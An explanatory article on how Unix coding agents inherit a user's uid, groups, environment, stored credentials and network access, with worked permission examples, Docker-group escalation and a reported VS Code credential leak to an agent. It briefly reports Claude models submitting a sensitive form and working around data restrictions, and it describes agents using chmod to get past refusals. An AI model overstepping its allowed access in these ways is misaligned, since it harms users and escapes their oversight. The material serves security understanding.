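# How agent processes inherit a user's identity and privileges on Unix

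## Users, processes and agents: the background

Unix is a family of operating systems that dates from about 1969, when Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories wrote a first version for a PDP-7 computer. Linux and macOS follow its design. Several people can have accounts on one Unix machine, and each account has a number called the user ID, or uid. When a person starts a program, it runs under that person's uid, and for most purposes the system treats the program's actions as the person's own.

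A text editor that saves a file on request runs under the uid of whoever starts it, and so does an agent, which is a program that receives a goal and chooses the commands to reach it. Researchers were building agents for Unix in the early 1990s and called them softbots. The coding agents of 2026 use large language models and work quite differently inside, but the same rule applies to them.

### Kernel, processes and files

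The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. An ordinary program cannot reach the disk directly, so it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel for a particular service. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974, later revised) describes the call that opens a file, which takes the file's name and a flag for reading, writing or both. If the call succeeds, it returns a small integer, called a file descriptor, which the program uses for all further reading and writing of that file.

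A process is a running program, with its own memory and its own record of which user it runs as. Users mostly start processes through the shell, a program that reads command lines and treats each one as a request to run another program. If a user types `ls`, the shell finds a program file of that name, creates a new process and runs the file in it. Most commands, like the shell itself, are ordinary programs stored in files. Ritchie and Thompson show that the shell can also read commands from a file and run them as if somebody had typed them.

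Every file has an owner, recorded as a uid, and belongs to a group, which is a numbered set of users, such as the people on one project. Nine permission bits allow or refuse reading, writing and execution, with three bits for the owner, three for members of the group and three for everybody else. Suppose a user called Ana owns `letter.txt`, the file's group is `staff`, and its bits are written `rw-r-----`. Ana can read and change the letter, her colleagues in `staff` can read it, and nobody else can access it. Ritchie (1977) explains in *On the Security of UNIX* that the kernel checks for a match with the owner first and then with the group, and applies the bits for other users only when both fail.

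The bits mean something slightly different for directories, and write permission is the difference that matters most for agents. Write permission on a directory lets a user create and delete files in it. Whether Ana can delete a letter therefore depends on the directory that holds it, and marking the letter read-only does not prevent its deletion. The same scheme covers devices, because Unix presents terminals, tape drives and disks as special files with their own owners and bits.

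One large exception is the superuser (uid 0, usually with the login name `root`), who is exempt from the ordinary checks. The superuser can read any file, change any file's owner or permission bits, and make system calls closed to other users. Ritchie called the idea of a superuser a "blemish on any protection scheme". The other large exception is the set-user-ID bit, which makes a program run with the uid of the program file's owner instead of the uid of the person who started it. A game can use it to update a table of scores that its players cannot edit.

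A process running under an ordinary uid cannot normally rewrite the system's own files, which limits the harm it can do to the machine as a whole. But the files a person would most hate to lose, such as letters, photographs and unfinished work, usually belong to that person's own uid, so a process running under that uid can destroy them without any special privilege.

### What discretionary access control was for

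Permission bits are one form of discretionary access control (DAC). The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), the department's standard for judging how far it could trust a computer system with classified and other sensitive information, gives the classic definition of DAC as "a means of restricting access to objects based on the identity of subjects" or of the groups they belong to. Objects are files and other things that hold information, and subjects are the active parties, generally people, processes or devices. The control is discretionary because "a subject with a certain access permission is capable of passing that permission" to any other subject, perhaps indirectly, unless a mandatory control prevents it.

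Mandatory access control compares a label on the information, such as a level of secrecy, with the clearance of whoever wants to see it, and the file's owner cannot override the result. Under discretionary access control (DAC) alone, Ana, as the owner of `letter.txt`, can open it to every user on the machine and close it again later. Any program she runs can do the same, because programs can change permission bits with an ordinary system call.

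The *Criteria* sort systems into divisions from D, the lowest, up to A, and first require DAC in class C1, one step above the bottom. A C1 system lets users protect private or project information and "keep other users from accidentally reading or destroying their data". The Department of Defense expected such a system to serve cooperating users whose data were all equally sensitive. Its examples of a suitable mechanism include "self/group/public controls", which roughly describes the Unix permission bits. Class C2 adds login procedures and audit records that make each user individually accountable. In both classes, DAC is meant to protect a user's data from people using other accounts.

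Ritchie wrote in 1977 that nobody had developed Unix with security "in any realistic sense" in mind, and that he and his colleagues had not had to deal with malicious users. He advised that to keep data private and intact it is necessary, "and largely sufficient, to make one's files inaccessible to others". This helps protect files from a colleague's processes but not from the owner's own processes, because the kernel gives them the owner's access.

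Jordan (1987), in *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems*, a companion to the American *Criteria*, called it a fundamental flaw that on most systems a program running for a user inherits all of that user's DAC rights. In the guide's example, Doe keeps a sensitive file that only Doe may read. Drake writes a Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden routine that copies Doe's file into one of Drake's, and persuades Doe to run it. DAC permits the copying because the program runs with Doe's identity. Jordan concluded that DAC can stop honest users from browsing and can prevent accidents, but that stopping a determined intruder requires other means, such as mandatory control.

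The trick depends on a program taking on the identity of the person who runs it, which is how programs normally run on Unix. This includes agents, though most of their makers, unlike Drake, mean no harm.

### Softbots and coding agents

A softbot, or software robot, is an agent that works in a software environment by issuing commands and interpreting their output. The term was current at the University of Washington, where Etzioni, Lesh and Segal described a general-purpose softbot called Rodney in *Building Softbots for UNIX* (1994). Rodney used Unix commands such as `mv` and `compress` to change its environment, and others such as `ls` and `pwd` to get information about it. Its user gave it a goal, and a planning program assembled the commands to achieve it, using descriptions of more than forty Unix commands. Rodney could watch a bulletin board and display any new post containing the word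 "bicycle", or compress at midnight every file larger than 10 megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week. It could also keep all the files in a shared directory readable by the group, so a program was already managing permission bits on its user's behalf.

A coding agent consists of a large language model and a framework, a program that runs on the user's machine. The model cannot access files directly. It produces structured requests, known as tool calls, and the framework carries them out and returns the results so that the model can produce its next request. One session may involve hundreds of these rounds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tools for working with files: built-in ones for reading, searching and editing, and a shell tool that can run any external command, from `rm` to a long build script. Both kinds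 run with the user's privileges, unless a sandbox confines the shell commands. Of the six products the paper examines closely (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and the Copilot agent in VS Code), only Codex and Cursor had a sandbox switched on by default.

The two designs have little in common as artificial intelligence. Rodney searched for a plan among commands that its makers had modelled by hand, whereas a language model can write almost any command line, including ones that nobody foresaw. But both interact with the operating system in much the same way. Rodney had a component, the executor, that only passed commands to the Unix shell and read the output. The shell tool of a coding agent starts its commands as subprocesses, which are new processes created by the framework.

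Ana could compress a large file by typing `compress results.dat`. Rodney or a coding agent could send the same command to a shell. Each time, a new process starts, runs the same program file and carries Ana's uid. `compress` works the same way regardless of who or what wrote the command. A coding agent's built-in tools skip the shell, but they make their system calls from the framework's own process, which also runs as Ana.

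Zhong and colleagues describe this as a new way of using a filesystem, because people used to access their files directly and now give a task to an agent, which decides which files to access. That seems right as a description of what millions of users do, but the arrangement is older, since Rodney's users had also stopped picking files one by one.

### Principals and ambient authority

Two terms from computer security help describe what an agent receives from its user. The first is principal. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as "the entity in a computer system to which authorizations are granted", and hence the unit of accountability. In other words, it is the party on whose behalf the system assumes a request is made. On Unix that party is normally a user account, so Ana's editor, mail program and coding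 agent are separate processes but the same principal.

Permissions stored with a file have to list the parties they apply to, and processes come and go too quickly for anyone to keep such a list up to date. Accounts change slowly, and administrators know whom they stand for. Systems of this type therefore map processes to what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls "broad equivalence classes". The drawback is that the permissions cannot distinguish one of Ana's programs from another.

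The same paper introduces the second term, ambient authority, for authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Its analogy is a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone worthy who walks up to them. Unix file permissions work the same way. A process that opens a file names the file but presents nothing to show that it should have access. The kernel grants or refuses the request according to the user the process runs as.

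A game of Solitaire needs only to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and save a score in one file. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) points out that on the systems then in wide use, including Unix, it ran with all of its player's privileges. It could delete any file the player could delete and search the player's email for something worth selling. The game probably does neither, but the permission bits don't prevent it.

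Unix can also give a program a file by passing it an open file descriptor instead of a name. The 2005 paper illustrates the difference with two commands that make the same copy. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two names to `cp`, which has to open both files itself and so must be able to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are all the file access it needs to make the copy. On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, just as `cp` does.

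Solitaire leaves most of its spare authority unused, because its programmers wrote no routine for deleting letters. An agent, however, works by running commands that move, rewrite and delete files, and it chooses those commands as it goes. Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent chooses an `rm` command that covers a folder of her letters. The process runs under Ana's uid, which has permission to delete the letters, even though she didn't ask for that. What information does the system have about a command chosen by the agent rather than the user?

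## From login to file access: how the identity is passed on and checked

When an agent runs `rm`, the kernel receives a system call from a process and identifies the user by the process credentials, a short list of user IDs and group IDs. If Ana's uid is 1000, both her editor and the `rm` her agent started have 1000 in their credentials.

Permission bits apply to users, but only processes make requests, so the system needs rules for deciding which user a process stands for. *Trojan Horse Resistant Discretionary Access Control*, by Mao, Li and colleagues, treats the permission bits and these rules as two separate parts of DAC. Ana sets the bits on her own files, but the system fixes the rules by which a process gets its uid.

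### Login

A program that logs people in has to run as the superuser, because an ordinary process may not take on another user's uid. When Ana logs in at a text terminal, the login program checks her password and looks up her uid, main group and any further groups in the list of accounts. A process running the login program then sets its groups to hers, sets its user IDs to her uid, 1000, and starts her shell. It has to set the groups first, because a process that has given up uid 0 can no longer choose its groups freely. It also can't go back to uid 0.

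Other services that start work for a user do much the same. Ubuntu's *execve* page calls this the common workflow of a privileged daemon (a daemon is a background program that provides a service). Graphical and remote logins also end with processes that run as uid 1000 and start the rest of the session.

Ana's password plays no further part in opening her files. From here on the kernel relies on the number.

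### How one program starts another

Unix starts programs in two steps, each with its own system call. The first call, `fork`, copies the calling process. The original is the parent and the copy is the child. Their memory is separate but starts with the same contents, and both continue from the same point in the same program. `fork` returns 0 in the child and the child's process ID in the parent, so the program can check which process it is running in.

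The Linux manual page for the *fork(2)* system call describes the child process as an exact duplicate of its parent, apart from a list of exceptions. For example, the child has a new process ID, its processor time count starts at zero, and it does not inherit its parent's timers. The user and group IDs are not among the exceptions, so the child has a copy of each.

The second call, `execve`, replaces the program inside an existing process. The kernel discards what made sense only for the old program, such as its code, data, memory mappings and signal handlers (routines that respond to messages from the kernel or other processes). The new program starts with fresh memory. The process ID stays the same, which is why the Ubuntu page says the call should not be described as "executing a new process". The process also keeps its real user ID and its groups. It keeps its effective user ID, the one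 used for permission checks, unless the new program's file has the set-user-ID bit.

Neither call has a parameter for the new program's identity. `fork` takes no arguments, and `execve` takes the path of a program file, a list of arguments and a list of settings. The programmers of an agent framework therefore don't need to write any code to give its commands the user's identity. To run the commands under another uid, they would need help from a process with superuser rights.

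The table follows Ana's uid from the login program to a command that her agent chose. The process IDs are invented.

| Event | Process ID | Program in the process | uid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The login program forks | 910 | `login` | 0 |
| The child sets its groups and user IDs | 910 | `login` | 1000 |
| The child executes Ana's shell | 910 | `bash` | 1000 |
| Ana starts the agent, and the shell forks | 940 | `bash` | 1000 |
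| The child executes the agent | 940 | agent | 1000 |
| The agent forks to run a command | 951 | agent | 1000 |
| The child executes the command | 951 | `rm` | 1000 |

The uid changes only once, in the second row, while the process still has superuser rights. Real sessions involve more processes than the table shows, and the extra ones also run as uid 1000. An agent often starts a shell for each command line, which adds another `fork` and `execve`, and a build script can add hundreds.

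Agents also write programs. If Ana's agent saves a Python script, makes it executable and runs it, the kernel executes the interpreter named on the script's first line, with the script as its argument. That process also has uid 1000. The owner of a program file normally doesn't affect which user the program runs as. On most systems `rm` belongs to root, but it runs as Ana when she or her agent starts it.

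The kernel records which process created which. Every process has a parent process ID, which `execve` doesn't change, so Ana can list her processes as a tree and find `rm` underneath the agent. But the kernel doesn't use parent process IDs when it checks access to a file.

### Real, effective, saved and filesystem IDs

The table gives one uid for each process, but Linux keeps four, which *credentials(7)* in the Linux manual pages defines as follows:

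- The real user ID identifies the owner of the process.
- The effective user ID determines what the process may do with shared resources. On most Unix systems these include files.
- The saved set-user-ID is a copy of the effective ID from the moment when the process executed its current program.
- The filesystem user ID exists only on Linux, which uses it instead of the effective ID for access to files. It changes automatically whenever the effective ID does.

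In an ordinary program, all four IDs are the same. They can differ in a set-user-ID program such as `passwd`, which lets Ana change her password. Its real ID is 1000, but its effective and saved IDs are 0, the uid of the program file's owner. The saved ID lets such a program lower its effective ID to 1000 for part of its work and then raise it back to 0.

Linux has a filesystem ID because it once let a process send signals to any process with the same effective ID. A file server that took on a client's effective ID would have exposed itself to the client's signals, and a separate ID for files avoided this. *path_resolution(7)*, also in the Linux manual pages, now calls the arrangement obsolete and advises against using the call that sets the filesystem ID separately.

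A process has the same four kinds of ID for groups, and it can also have a list of supplementary groups, which count equally when the kernel checks its access to a file. Linux allowed 32 supplementary groups until version 2.6.4 and has since allowed 65,536. Ana's agent has both of her groups: her main group, number 1000, which contains only her, and her one supplementary group, `staff`, number 2000.

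Ana can check this for any of her processes by reading the `status` file in the process's directory under `/proc`. In the agent's file, the user ID line contains 1000 four times. A framework's built-in file tools give the same result even if they run in a separate thread, because the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems requires all threads of a process to share their credentials.

### What else a process inherits

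The third argument to `execve` is a list of environment variables, which are strings of the form `name=value`. Programs use them to find, for example, the user's home directory and the places to look for commands. The calling program specifies which variables to pass, and shells pass all those the user has marked for export. An agent that Ana starts from her shell therefore receives her exported variables, including any passwords or access keys stored in them.

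A child process also inherits copies of its parent's open file descriptors, which stay open through `execve` unless a program has marked them to close. The kernel checks the permission bits when a process opens a file, not each time it reads the file. If the agent already has a file open when Ana changes the bits to deny it access, it can keep reading the file.

A process also inherits its working directory, the starting point for any path that does not begin with a slash. Suppose an agent's framework starts a new shell for every command line, always in the project directory. The agent sends `cd scratch`, then sends `rm -r *` as a second command line. The first shell changed only its own working directory and has since exited, so the second shell deletes the contents of the project. The kernel allows this because uid 1000 has permission to delete either set of files.

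The last item is the default file mode. People usually write a mode as three octal digits, one each for the owner, the group and others. Each digit is the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for execution. Thus `rw-r-----` is 640, and programmers put a zero in front to mark the number as octal. Most programs request mode 0666 when they create a file, and the kernel removes any bits that are set in the umask. With a umask of 022 the result is 0644, as in the example in *umask(2)* in the Linux manual pages. A child process inherits the umask through `fork`, and `execve` leaves it unchanged.

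So the files an agent creates belong to Ana and have the same mode as her own new files, unless the agent asks for a different mode. The usual umask varies between systems. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, noted in the discussion of Villemoes's patch *fs/namei.c* (2020) that Fedora uses 002 for ordinary users whose main group shares their username. Their new files have mode 0664, which lets the file's group write to them.

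### The permission check

Suppose the agent tries to read `/home/ana/letters/letter.txt`. The kernel follows the path from left to right and requires search permission on every directory, which the directory's execute bit represents. If the agent lacks search permission on any of them, the request fails there, regardless of the file's own permission bits.

A part of the path may be a symbolic link, which is a file containing another path. The kernel follows these links, up to 40 for one path, so a link inside Ana's project can lead to a file outside it. The agent still needs permission for the directories and the file that the link leads to, which it has if they are Ana's.

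When the kernel reaches the file, it checks the three permission bits of the first class that matches (owner, group or others) and allows the request if they include every permission requested. It ignores the later classes, even if they would grant more access. If Ana owns a file with mode 0060, other members of the file's group can read and write it, but she can't, even if she belongs to the group.

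The same rule can be written as a short formula. Let *u* be the process's user ID and *G* the set of its groups. The file has owner *o*, group *g* and mode *m*. The operation *q* is 4 for reading, 2 for writing, 1 for execution or search, or the sum of these values for a combination.

```
s = 6   if u = o
s = 3   if u ≠ o and g is in G
s = 0   otherwise

allow(u, G, o, g, m, q)   if and only if   q AND NOT (m >> s) = 0
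```

The expression `m >> s` shifts the mode right by *s* binary places, which moves the three relevant bits to the end. AND NOT then picks out any requested permission that those bits don't grant. Ana's letter has mode 0640, or 110 100 000 in binary. If a colleague in `staff` tries to write to it, *s* is 3 and the last three bits after the shift are 100. A write request is 010, and 010 AND NOT 100 is 010, so the kernel refuses. If Ana tries, *s* is 6 and the bits are 110, so the result is 000 and the kernel allows the write.

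The Linux function that does this, `acl_permission_check`, follows the formula closely. It runs often. Opening `/usr/include/sys/stat.h` alone takes five checks, as Villemoes pointed out. He measured that looking up groups took about 0.1 percent of processor time while he compiled a large number of programs. Torvalds then rewrote the function so that it looks up groups only when the group's bits and the bits for others would lead to different results. With Torvalds's later patch *fs*, the kernel normally allows access without comparing any user IDs if everybody may use the file in the way requested. Neither change affects who gets access.

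The formula leaves out access control lists and mandatory controls. A file can have an access control list with entries for further named users and groups, as *acl(5)* in the Linux manual pages describes. The list can change the result for anyone except the owner. Mandatory controls, where a system has them, can refuse a request that the permission bits allow.

Linux divides the superuser's powers into units called capabilities. One of these lets the superuser bypass file permission checks, except that executing a file still requires at least one of its three execute bits to be set.

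For an ordinary process and a file without such extras, the check uses only the six arguments of `allow`. The first two come from the credentials, the next three from the file, and the last from the system call. The check does not use the program's name or the command line.

### A worked example

Ana's agent runs as uid 1000 with groups 1000 and 2000. It tries to read, overwrite and delete a private file of Ana's, a plan that belongs to her colleague Ben (uid 1001), and a system file. It has search permission on every directory further up each path.

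| File | Owner, group, mode | Owner, group, mode of its directory | Read | Overwrite | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/diary.txt` | 1000, 1000, 0600 | 1000, 1000, 0700 | yes | yes | yes |
| `/srv/project/plan.txt` | 1001, 2000, 0664 | 1001, 2000, 0755 | yes | yes | no |
| `/etc/hosts` | 0, 0, 0644 | 0, 0, 0755 | yes | no | no |

The diary belongs to uid 1000, so the owner's digit applies to the agent. In mode 0600 that digit is 6, so the agent can read (4) and write (2) the file, while Ben can do neither.

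The agent does not own the plan, but the plan's group is 2000, so the second digit applies, which is also 6. Neither the owner nor the group of the system file matches, so the last digit applies. It is 4, which allows only reading.

Permission to delete a file depends on the mode of its directory. The system call behind `rm` is `unlink`, which needs both write and search permission on the directory, according to *unlink(2)* in the Linux manual pages, so *q* is 2 + 1 = 3. The agent has the owner's digit, 7, in `/home/ana`, so it can delete the diary. In `/srv/project` it has the group's digit, 5, which lacks the 2 for writing, so it cannot delete files there. The plan is still not safe, because an agent that can write to a file can erase its contents without deleting it.

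If Ben had given the directory mode 0775, the agent could have deleted the plan too. Many systems guard shared directories against this with the sticky bit, which lets only the file's owner, the directory's owner and privileged processes delete a file. It would stop Ana's agent from deleting Ben's plan but not from deleting Ana's own files in the same directory.

`rm` prompts for confirmation before deleting a file that its user doesn't have permission to write to, but only if its input comes from a terminal and the command doesn't include the `-f` option. Agents often run commands without a terminal, in which case `rm` doesn't prompt. The kernel doesn't move deleted files to a trash folder. Once a file's last name is gone and no process has the file open, the kernel makes its space available for reuse.

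The superuser can mark a file as immutable, and `unlink` then fails even for a process with the owner's uid. Ana could protect a few finished documents this way, but she would need superuser rights each time she wanted to change them.

### Changing the permissions

According to *chmod(2)* in the Linux manual pages, a process can change a file's mode if its effective user ID matches the file's owner, or if it is privileged. The agent can therefore change the permissions on Ana's files, as she can, in addition to having her access to them.

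Suppose Ana sets her diary's mode to 0400, so that even she can only read it. When the agent tries to add a line, the kernel refuses because the owner's digit, 4, doesn't include the 2 needed for writing. The agent can then run `chmod u+w diary.txt` and write to the file. When the agent's uid owns a file, the agent can get past a refusal based on the mode bits with one extra command. Such a refusal can still stop a careless overwrite by a program that gives up at the first error. But a coding agent reads error messages in order to work around them, and changing the mode is an ordinary way to deal with "Permission denied".

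The agent might also make the diary readable by every user for a harmless purpose. For example, it might set the diary to 0644 and Ana's home directory to 0755 so that a web server can display a page from the same directory. These permissions remain after the agent exits.

The agent can write to Ben's plan but cannot change its mode, because uid 1000 does not own the file. The softbot Rodney would have met the same limit when it kept a shared directory readable by the group, and could have changed the modes only of files that its own user owned. But the agent can copy Ben's plan into a new file, which belongs to uid 1000, and make that copy readable by everyone. The agent can therefore decide who gets access to the contents of any file that Ana can read, even if she does not own it.

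### Signals and inspection of other processes

The uid also determines which processes may send signals to one another. A signal is a short message that can tell a process to stop, continue or exit. According to *kill(2)* in the Linux manual pages, an unprivileged process may send a signal if its real or effective user ID equals the target's real or saved user ID. These IDs are all 1000 for both the agent and Ana's editor, so the agent can terminate the editor, and any unsaved work would be lost.

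This could easily happen by accident. An agent starting a test server may find the network port already in use and send a signal to end the program using it. If that program is a database Ana started in another window, the kernel treats the signal as if she had sent it. A single call can signal every process that the sender has permission to signal, except the system's first process. If the agent used that call to send the signal that forces an exit, most of Ana's session would end.

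Ana can signal the agent under the same rule, usually by pressing Control-C. This sends a signal to her terminal's foreground process group, which normally includes the agent. The signal does not reach commands that the agent has left running in the background in a separate process group, so they keep running as uid 1000 until they finish or something else stops them.

The agent's processes also count towards Ana's limits. Linux can cap the number of processes and threads for each real user ID, and `fork` fails once the count reaches the cap. If an agent's script creates processes in an endless loop, Ana's own shell may no longer be able to start a command.

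Inspection goes further than signalling. The system call `ptrace`, which debuggers use, lets one process read and change another's memory. In its classic form it works on any process with the same uid, apart from those that have opted out or have changed their privileges. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page calls this a troubling weakness, because an attacker who takes over a chat program can go on to extract passwords or keys from the same user's browser. The page describes Yama, an optional part of the kernel that limits `ptrace`. It has four settings:

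- 0 keeps the classic rule.
- 1 lets a process attach only to its own descendants, or to a process that has named it as an allowed debugger.
- 2 reserves `ptrace` for processes with a particular superuser capability.
- 3 stops processes from attaching at all, and nobody can change the setting back while the system is running.

Under setting 1, Ana's agent can debug the programs it starts, as coding agents normally do, but it cannot attach to her browser. The restriction separates processes that share a uid, which the permission bits cannot do. It covers only debugging access, so the agent can still read any file the browser stores under Ana's uid.

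### Groups that control a superuser service

The system file in the worked example was safe because the agent had neither uid 0 nor the right group. On many developers' machines, membership in the group `docker` removes this protection. Docker runs programs in containers, which are sets of processes with their own restricted view of files and network. In the standard installation, a daemon running as root creates the containers. Members of `docker` can send it requests through a socket, a special file that processes use to exchange messages.

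Docker warns in its installation guide that membership of this group "grants root-level privileges". This is because a user can ask the daemon to start a container that shares any directory of the host, including the root directory, and the container can then change the host's files without restriction, according to Docker's security documentation.

Suppose Ana joined the `docker` group, whose gid is 998, so that she could run containers without typing a password each time. Her login shell has 998 among its supplementary groups, and so do her agent and every command the agent runs. When the agent connects to the socket, the group matches, so the permission check allows the connection. The agent's uid is still 1000, and it still cannot write to `/etc/hosts` directly. But it can use the daemon to start a container that writes to the file with root's permissions. The check has worked correctly,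 because the kernel checks each process's own credentials, and the daemon's uid is 0.

The same reasoning applies to any group that gives its members access as powerful as the superuser's. On many Linux systems, members of the `disk` group can read and write the disk devices directly, bypassing the permission bits of the files stored on them. Membership of a group that may use `sudo` is usually less dangerous in this respect, because `sudo` normally asks for a password before it runs a command as root.

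Removing a user from a group does not affect processes that are already running, because each has its own copy of the group list. According to Docker, the user has to log out of the session completely for the change to take effect, and opening a new terminal is not enough. If Ana removes herself from `docker` while her agent is working, the agent keeps group 998 until it exits.

The guide also describes a narrower arrangement, in which Ana stays out of the group, the superuser sets a password for it, and she uses `newgrp` to open one shell that has the group. Only that shell and its descendants can then reach the daemon, so an agent that she starts elsewhere has no access. This separation works only as long as the agent does nothing to get around it. Malicious code running under Ana's uid can change her shell's startup files or her scripts and wait until she uses them in the shell that has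 the group. For stronger isolation, Docker recommends running the daemon without root privileges or running Docker inside a virtual machine.

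## Network access and stored credentials

Ana's agent can also act on systems where her uid doesn't apply, such as a website that hosts her code or the servers her employer rents. It needs a network connection, which Unix lets almost any process make. It usually also needs a password, key or token, and Ana's programs have often saved one in a file that processes running under her uid can read.

### Outgoing connections

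To contact a web server, a process makes two system calls. `socket` creates one end of a connection and returns a file descriptor for it. `connect` then links it to a remote address and a port, a number that identifies which program on the receiving machine should get the data. The process can then read and write through the descriptor much as it would with a file.

A remote address has no owner, group or mode, so the kernel has nothing to compare the process's credentials with. Unless someone has added further controls, any process can connect to any address the machine can reach.

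An agent that can read Ana's diary can therefore also send the text to any server that will accept it. Unix checks only whether the agent may open the file. `curl`, a common program for transferring data, can read and send a file in a single command.

Classic Unix lets only a process with superuser rights claim a port below 1024. This matters mainly for servers, such as mail servers, which listen on port 25, and web servers, which listen on ports 80 and 443. The rule prevents an ordinary user of a shared machine from running a fake login service on the standard port and collecting other people's passwords. It hardly affects agents, because the test servers they start can use a higher port, such as 8080, and the kernel normally picks a high port for the local end of an outgoing connection.

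### Firewall rules keyed to a uid

Linux administrators can add a check on the uid through the firewall, the part of the system that filters network packets. Debian's *libxt_owner.man*, the manual text for this feature, describes rules that match a packet by the user or group that owns the socket it came from. The superuser could cut off Ana's account with one line:

```
iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner 1000 -j REJECT
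```

The firewall then rejects every outgoing IPv4 packet from a socket that belongs to uid 1000. This kind of filtering was added to the original Unix scheme later. The rule relies on the Linux kernel's `xt_owner` code, whose copyright notices start in 2000, about three decades after the first version of Unix.

The rule does little to control an agent that shares Ana's uid, because it also cuts off her browser and mail program. An older manual from Netfilter, the project that develops the Linux firewall, also lists options for matching a process ID, session or command name, which could have distinguished the agent from the browser. Debian's current manual no longer has these options. The command name would have been a weak test, since an agent can copy a program to a file with a different name. A rule that matches a uid is much more useful when the agent has its own uid.

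Even then, the match works only for packets that start on the machine. According to Debian's text, forwarded packets have no socket associated with them. Packets from a Docker container usually reach the host's firewall as forwarded packets, so an agent that can start containers can send data from one without matching the rule.

An organisation can also cut off the network for a whole activity, whatever uids its processes run under. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data, with minimal real-world impact. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that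 its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Keys, tokens and browser sessions

Many Linux systems assign uid 1000 to the first user account, so many people share Ana's uid. A remote service can't identify her by it and requires other proof of identity. Her programs save that proof so she doesn't have to enter it every time, usually in her home directory with mode 0600. The standard SSH program won't use a private key that other users can read. Neither precaution stops her agent from reading these files, because it has her uid.

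SSH, short for Secure Shell, is the usual way to log in to another Unix machine. Suppose Ana has an account on a server, where her uid is 5012. Her private key is in a file on her laptop, and the matching public key is in a list in her home directory on the server. A login takes the following steps:

1. A process on the laptop, with uid 1000, runs `ssh` with the server's name.
2. `ssh` reads the private key, which the laptop's kernel allows because uid 1000 owns the file.
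3. `ssh` uses the key to sign a message that includes an identifier for this connection.
4. The server verifies the signature with the public key and starts a shell with uid 5012.

The server's kernel applies its own permission checks, using user ID 5012. A process that had Ana's authority on the laptop now has her authority on the server too. The signature proves that the process could use her key, but not whether Ana or her agent ran the command.

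Ana can encrypt the private key with a passphrase, which makes the file useless without the passphrase. Many people then load the decrypted key into `ssh-agent`, a background program that signs messages for other programs. Programs contact it through a local socket, whose path is stored in the environment variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`. Ana's coding agent inherits this variable with the rest of her environment, so it can log in to the server without reading the key or knowing the passphrase. `ssh-agent` can ask the user to confirm each signature, but only if the user chose that option when loading the key.

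Other stored credentials give similar access:

| Credential | Usual location on Linux | What a process can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| SSH private key | `~/.ssh/` | log in to Ana's accounts on other machines |
| Amazon cloud access key | `~/.aws/credentials` | manage the servers and data that the key covers |
| Kubernetes configuration | `~/.kube/config` | control programs on a cluster of servers |
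| Token for the npm package registry | `~/.npmrc` | publish new versions of Ana's packages |
| Session cookies | the browser's profile directory | use websites where Ana has logged in |

A cloud provider allows or refuses each request based on the permissions attached to the cloud key used to make it. Ana may be an ordinary user on her laptop and still have a key that can delete her company's main database. The provider's command-line program finds the key automatically, so the agent doesn't need to look for it. The program uses the same key for every request the agent makes through it, whether or not the request is part of a task Ana gave the agent.

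Kubernetes, which runs programs on clusters of servers, adds the risk of sending a command to the wrong cluster. Its configuration file can list several clusters, and commands go to whichever one the user selected last. If Ana switched to the live cluster to investigate a fault and forgot to switch back, her agent's command to delete a test service will go to the live cluster. The agent that ran `rm -r *` in the wrong directory made the same kind of mistake, but here the damage is on other people's machines.

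A package registry token can let code written by an agent run on other users' machines. If Ana's agent uses her token to publish a new version of her package, Ben's machine may download it during a routine update. When Ben runs it, the code the agent wrote runs under his uid and can access his files. Registries can reduce this risk by requiring a second proof of identity before accepting a new version.

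After a user logs in, a website issues a session cookie, a piece of data that identifies the browser. The browser returns it with each later request, so the site doesn't ask again for the password or a code from the user's phone. A process that copies the cookie can often continue the session from another program. Firefox stores its cookies unencrypted in a file owned by the user's uid. On most Linux desktops, Chrome encrypts them with a key from the desktop's password store, but the store is usually unlocked while the user is logged in, and other programs in the same desktop session can get the key from it. Yama's limits on debugging don't prevent this, since the agent can get the cookies without reading the browser's memory.

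### A credential that came and went

The owner of an account can limit what a token may do. For example, GitHub can issue a token that works for only one repository. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (Huang, 2026) describes an agent set up with such a token. Huang ran OpenClaw day and night on a Raspberry Pi and instructed it by WhatsApp. The only GitHub credential he gave it was a token for the repository it was supposed to work on.

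Huang also used the Pi for his own programming. He connected to it with VS Code, a code editor that can run part of itself on a remote machine. SSH's agent forwarding option lets programs on the remote machine use the keys in the user's local `ssh-agent`. Huang had turned this option off and assumed his other repositories were safe.

In a test in February 2026, he connected to the Pi from VS Code and started a small Python program inside tmux, which keeps terminal sessions running after the user disconnects. He then closed the connection. Later he asked OpenClaw to restart the program, and the agent did so through the tmux session.

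Next he asked OpenClaw to check whether it could clone an unrelated private repository from the same session. Git tried to get credentials through a socket in `/run/user/1000` but got no response because VS Code was no longer connected. GitHub then refused access to the repository.

Huang reconnected VS Code to work on something else and sent the agent the same request. This time the clone succeeded, and the agent listed the repository's files, including `INTERNAL_ONLY.md`. The editor's server process on the Pi was again providing his GitHub login through the socket. According to Huang, VS Code sets this up for users who are logged in to GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. He also confirmed that `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` was empty, which rules out SSH agent forwarding.

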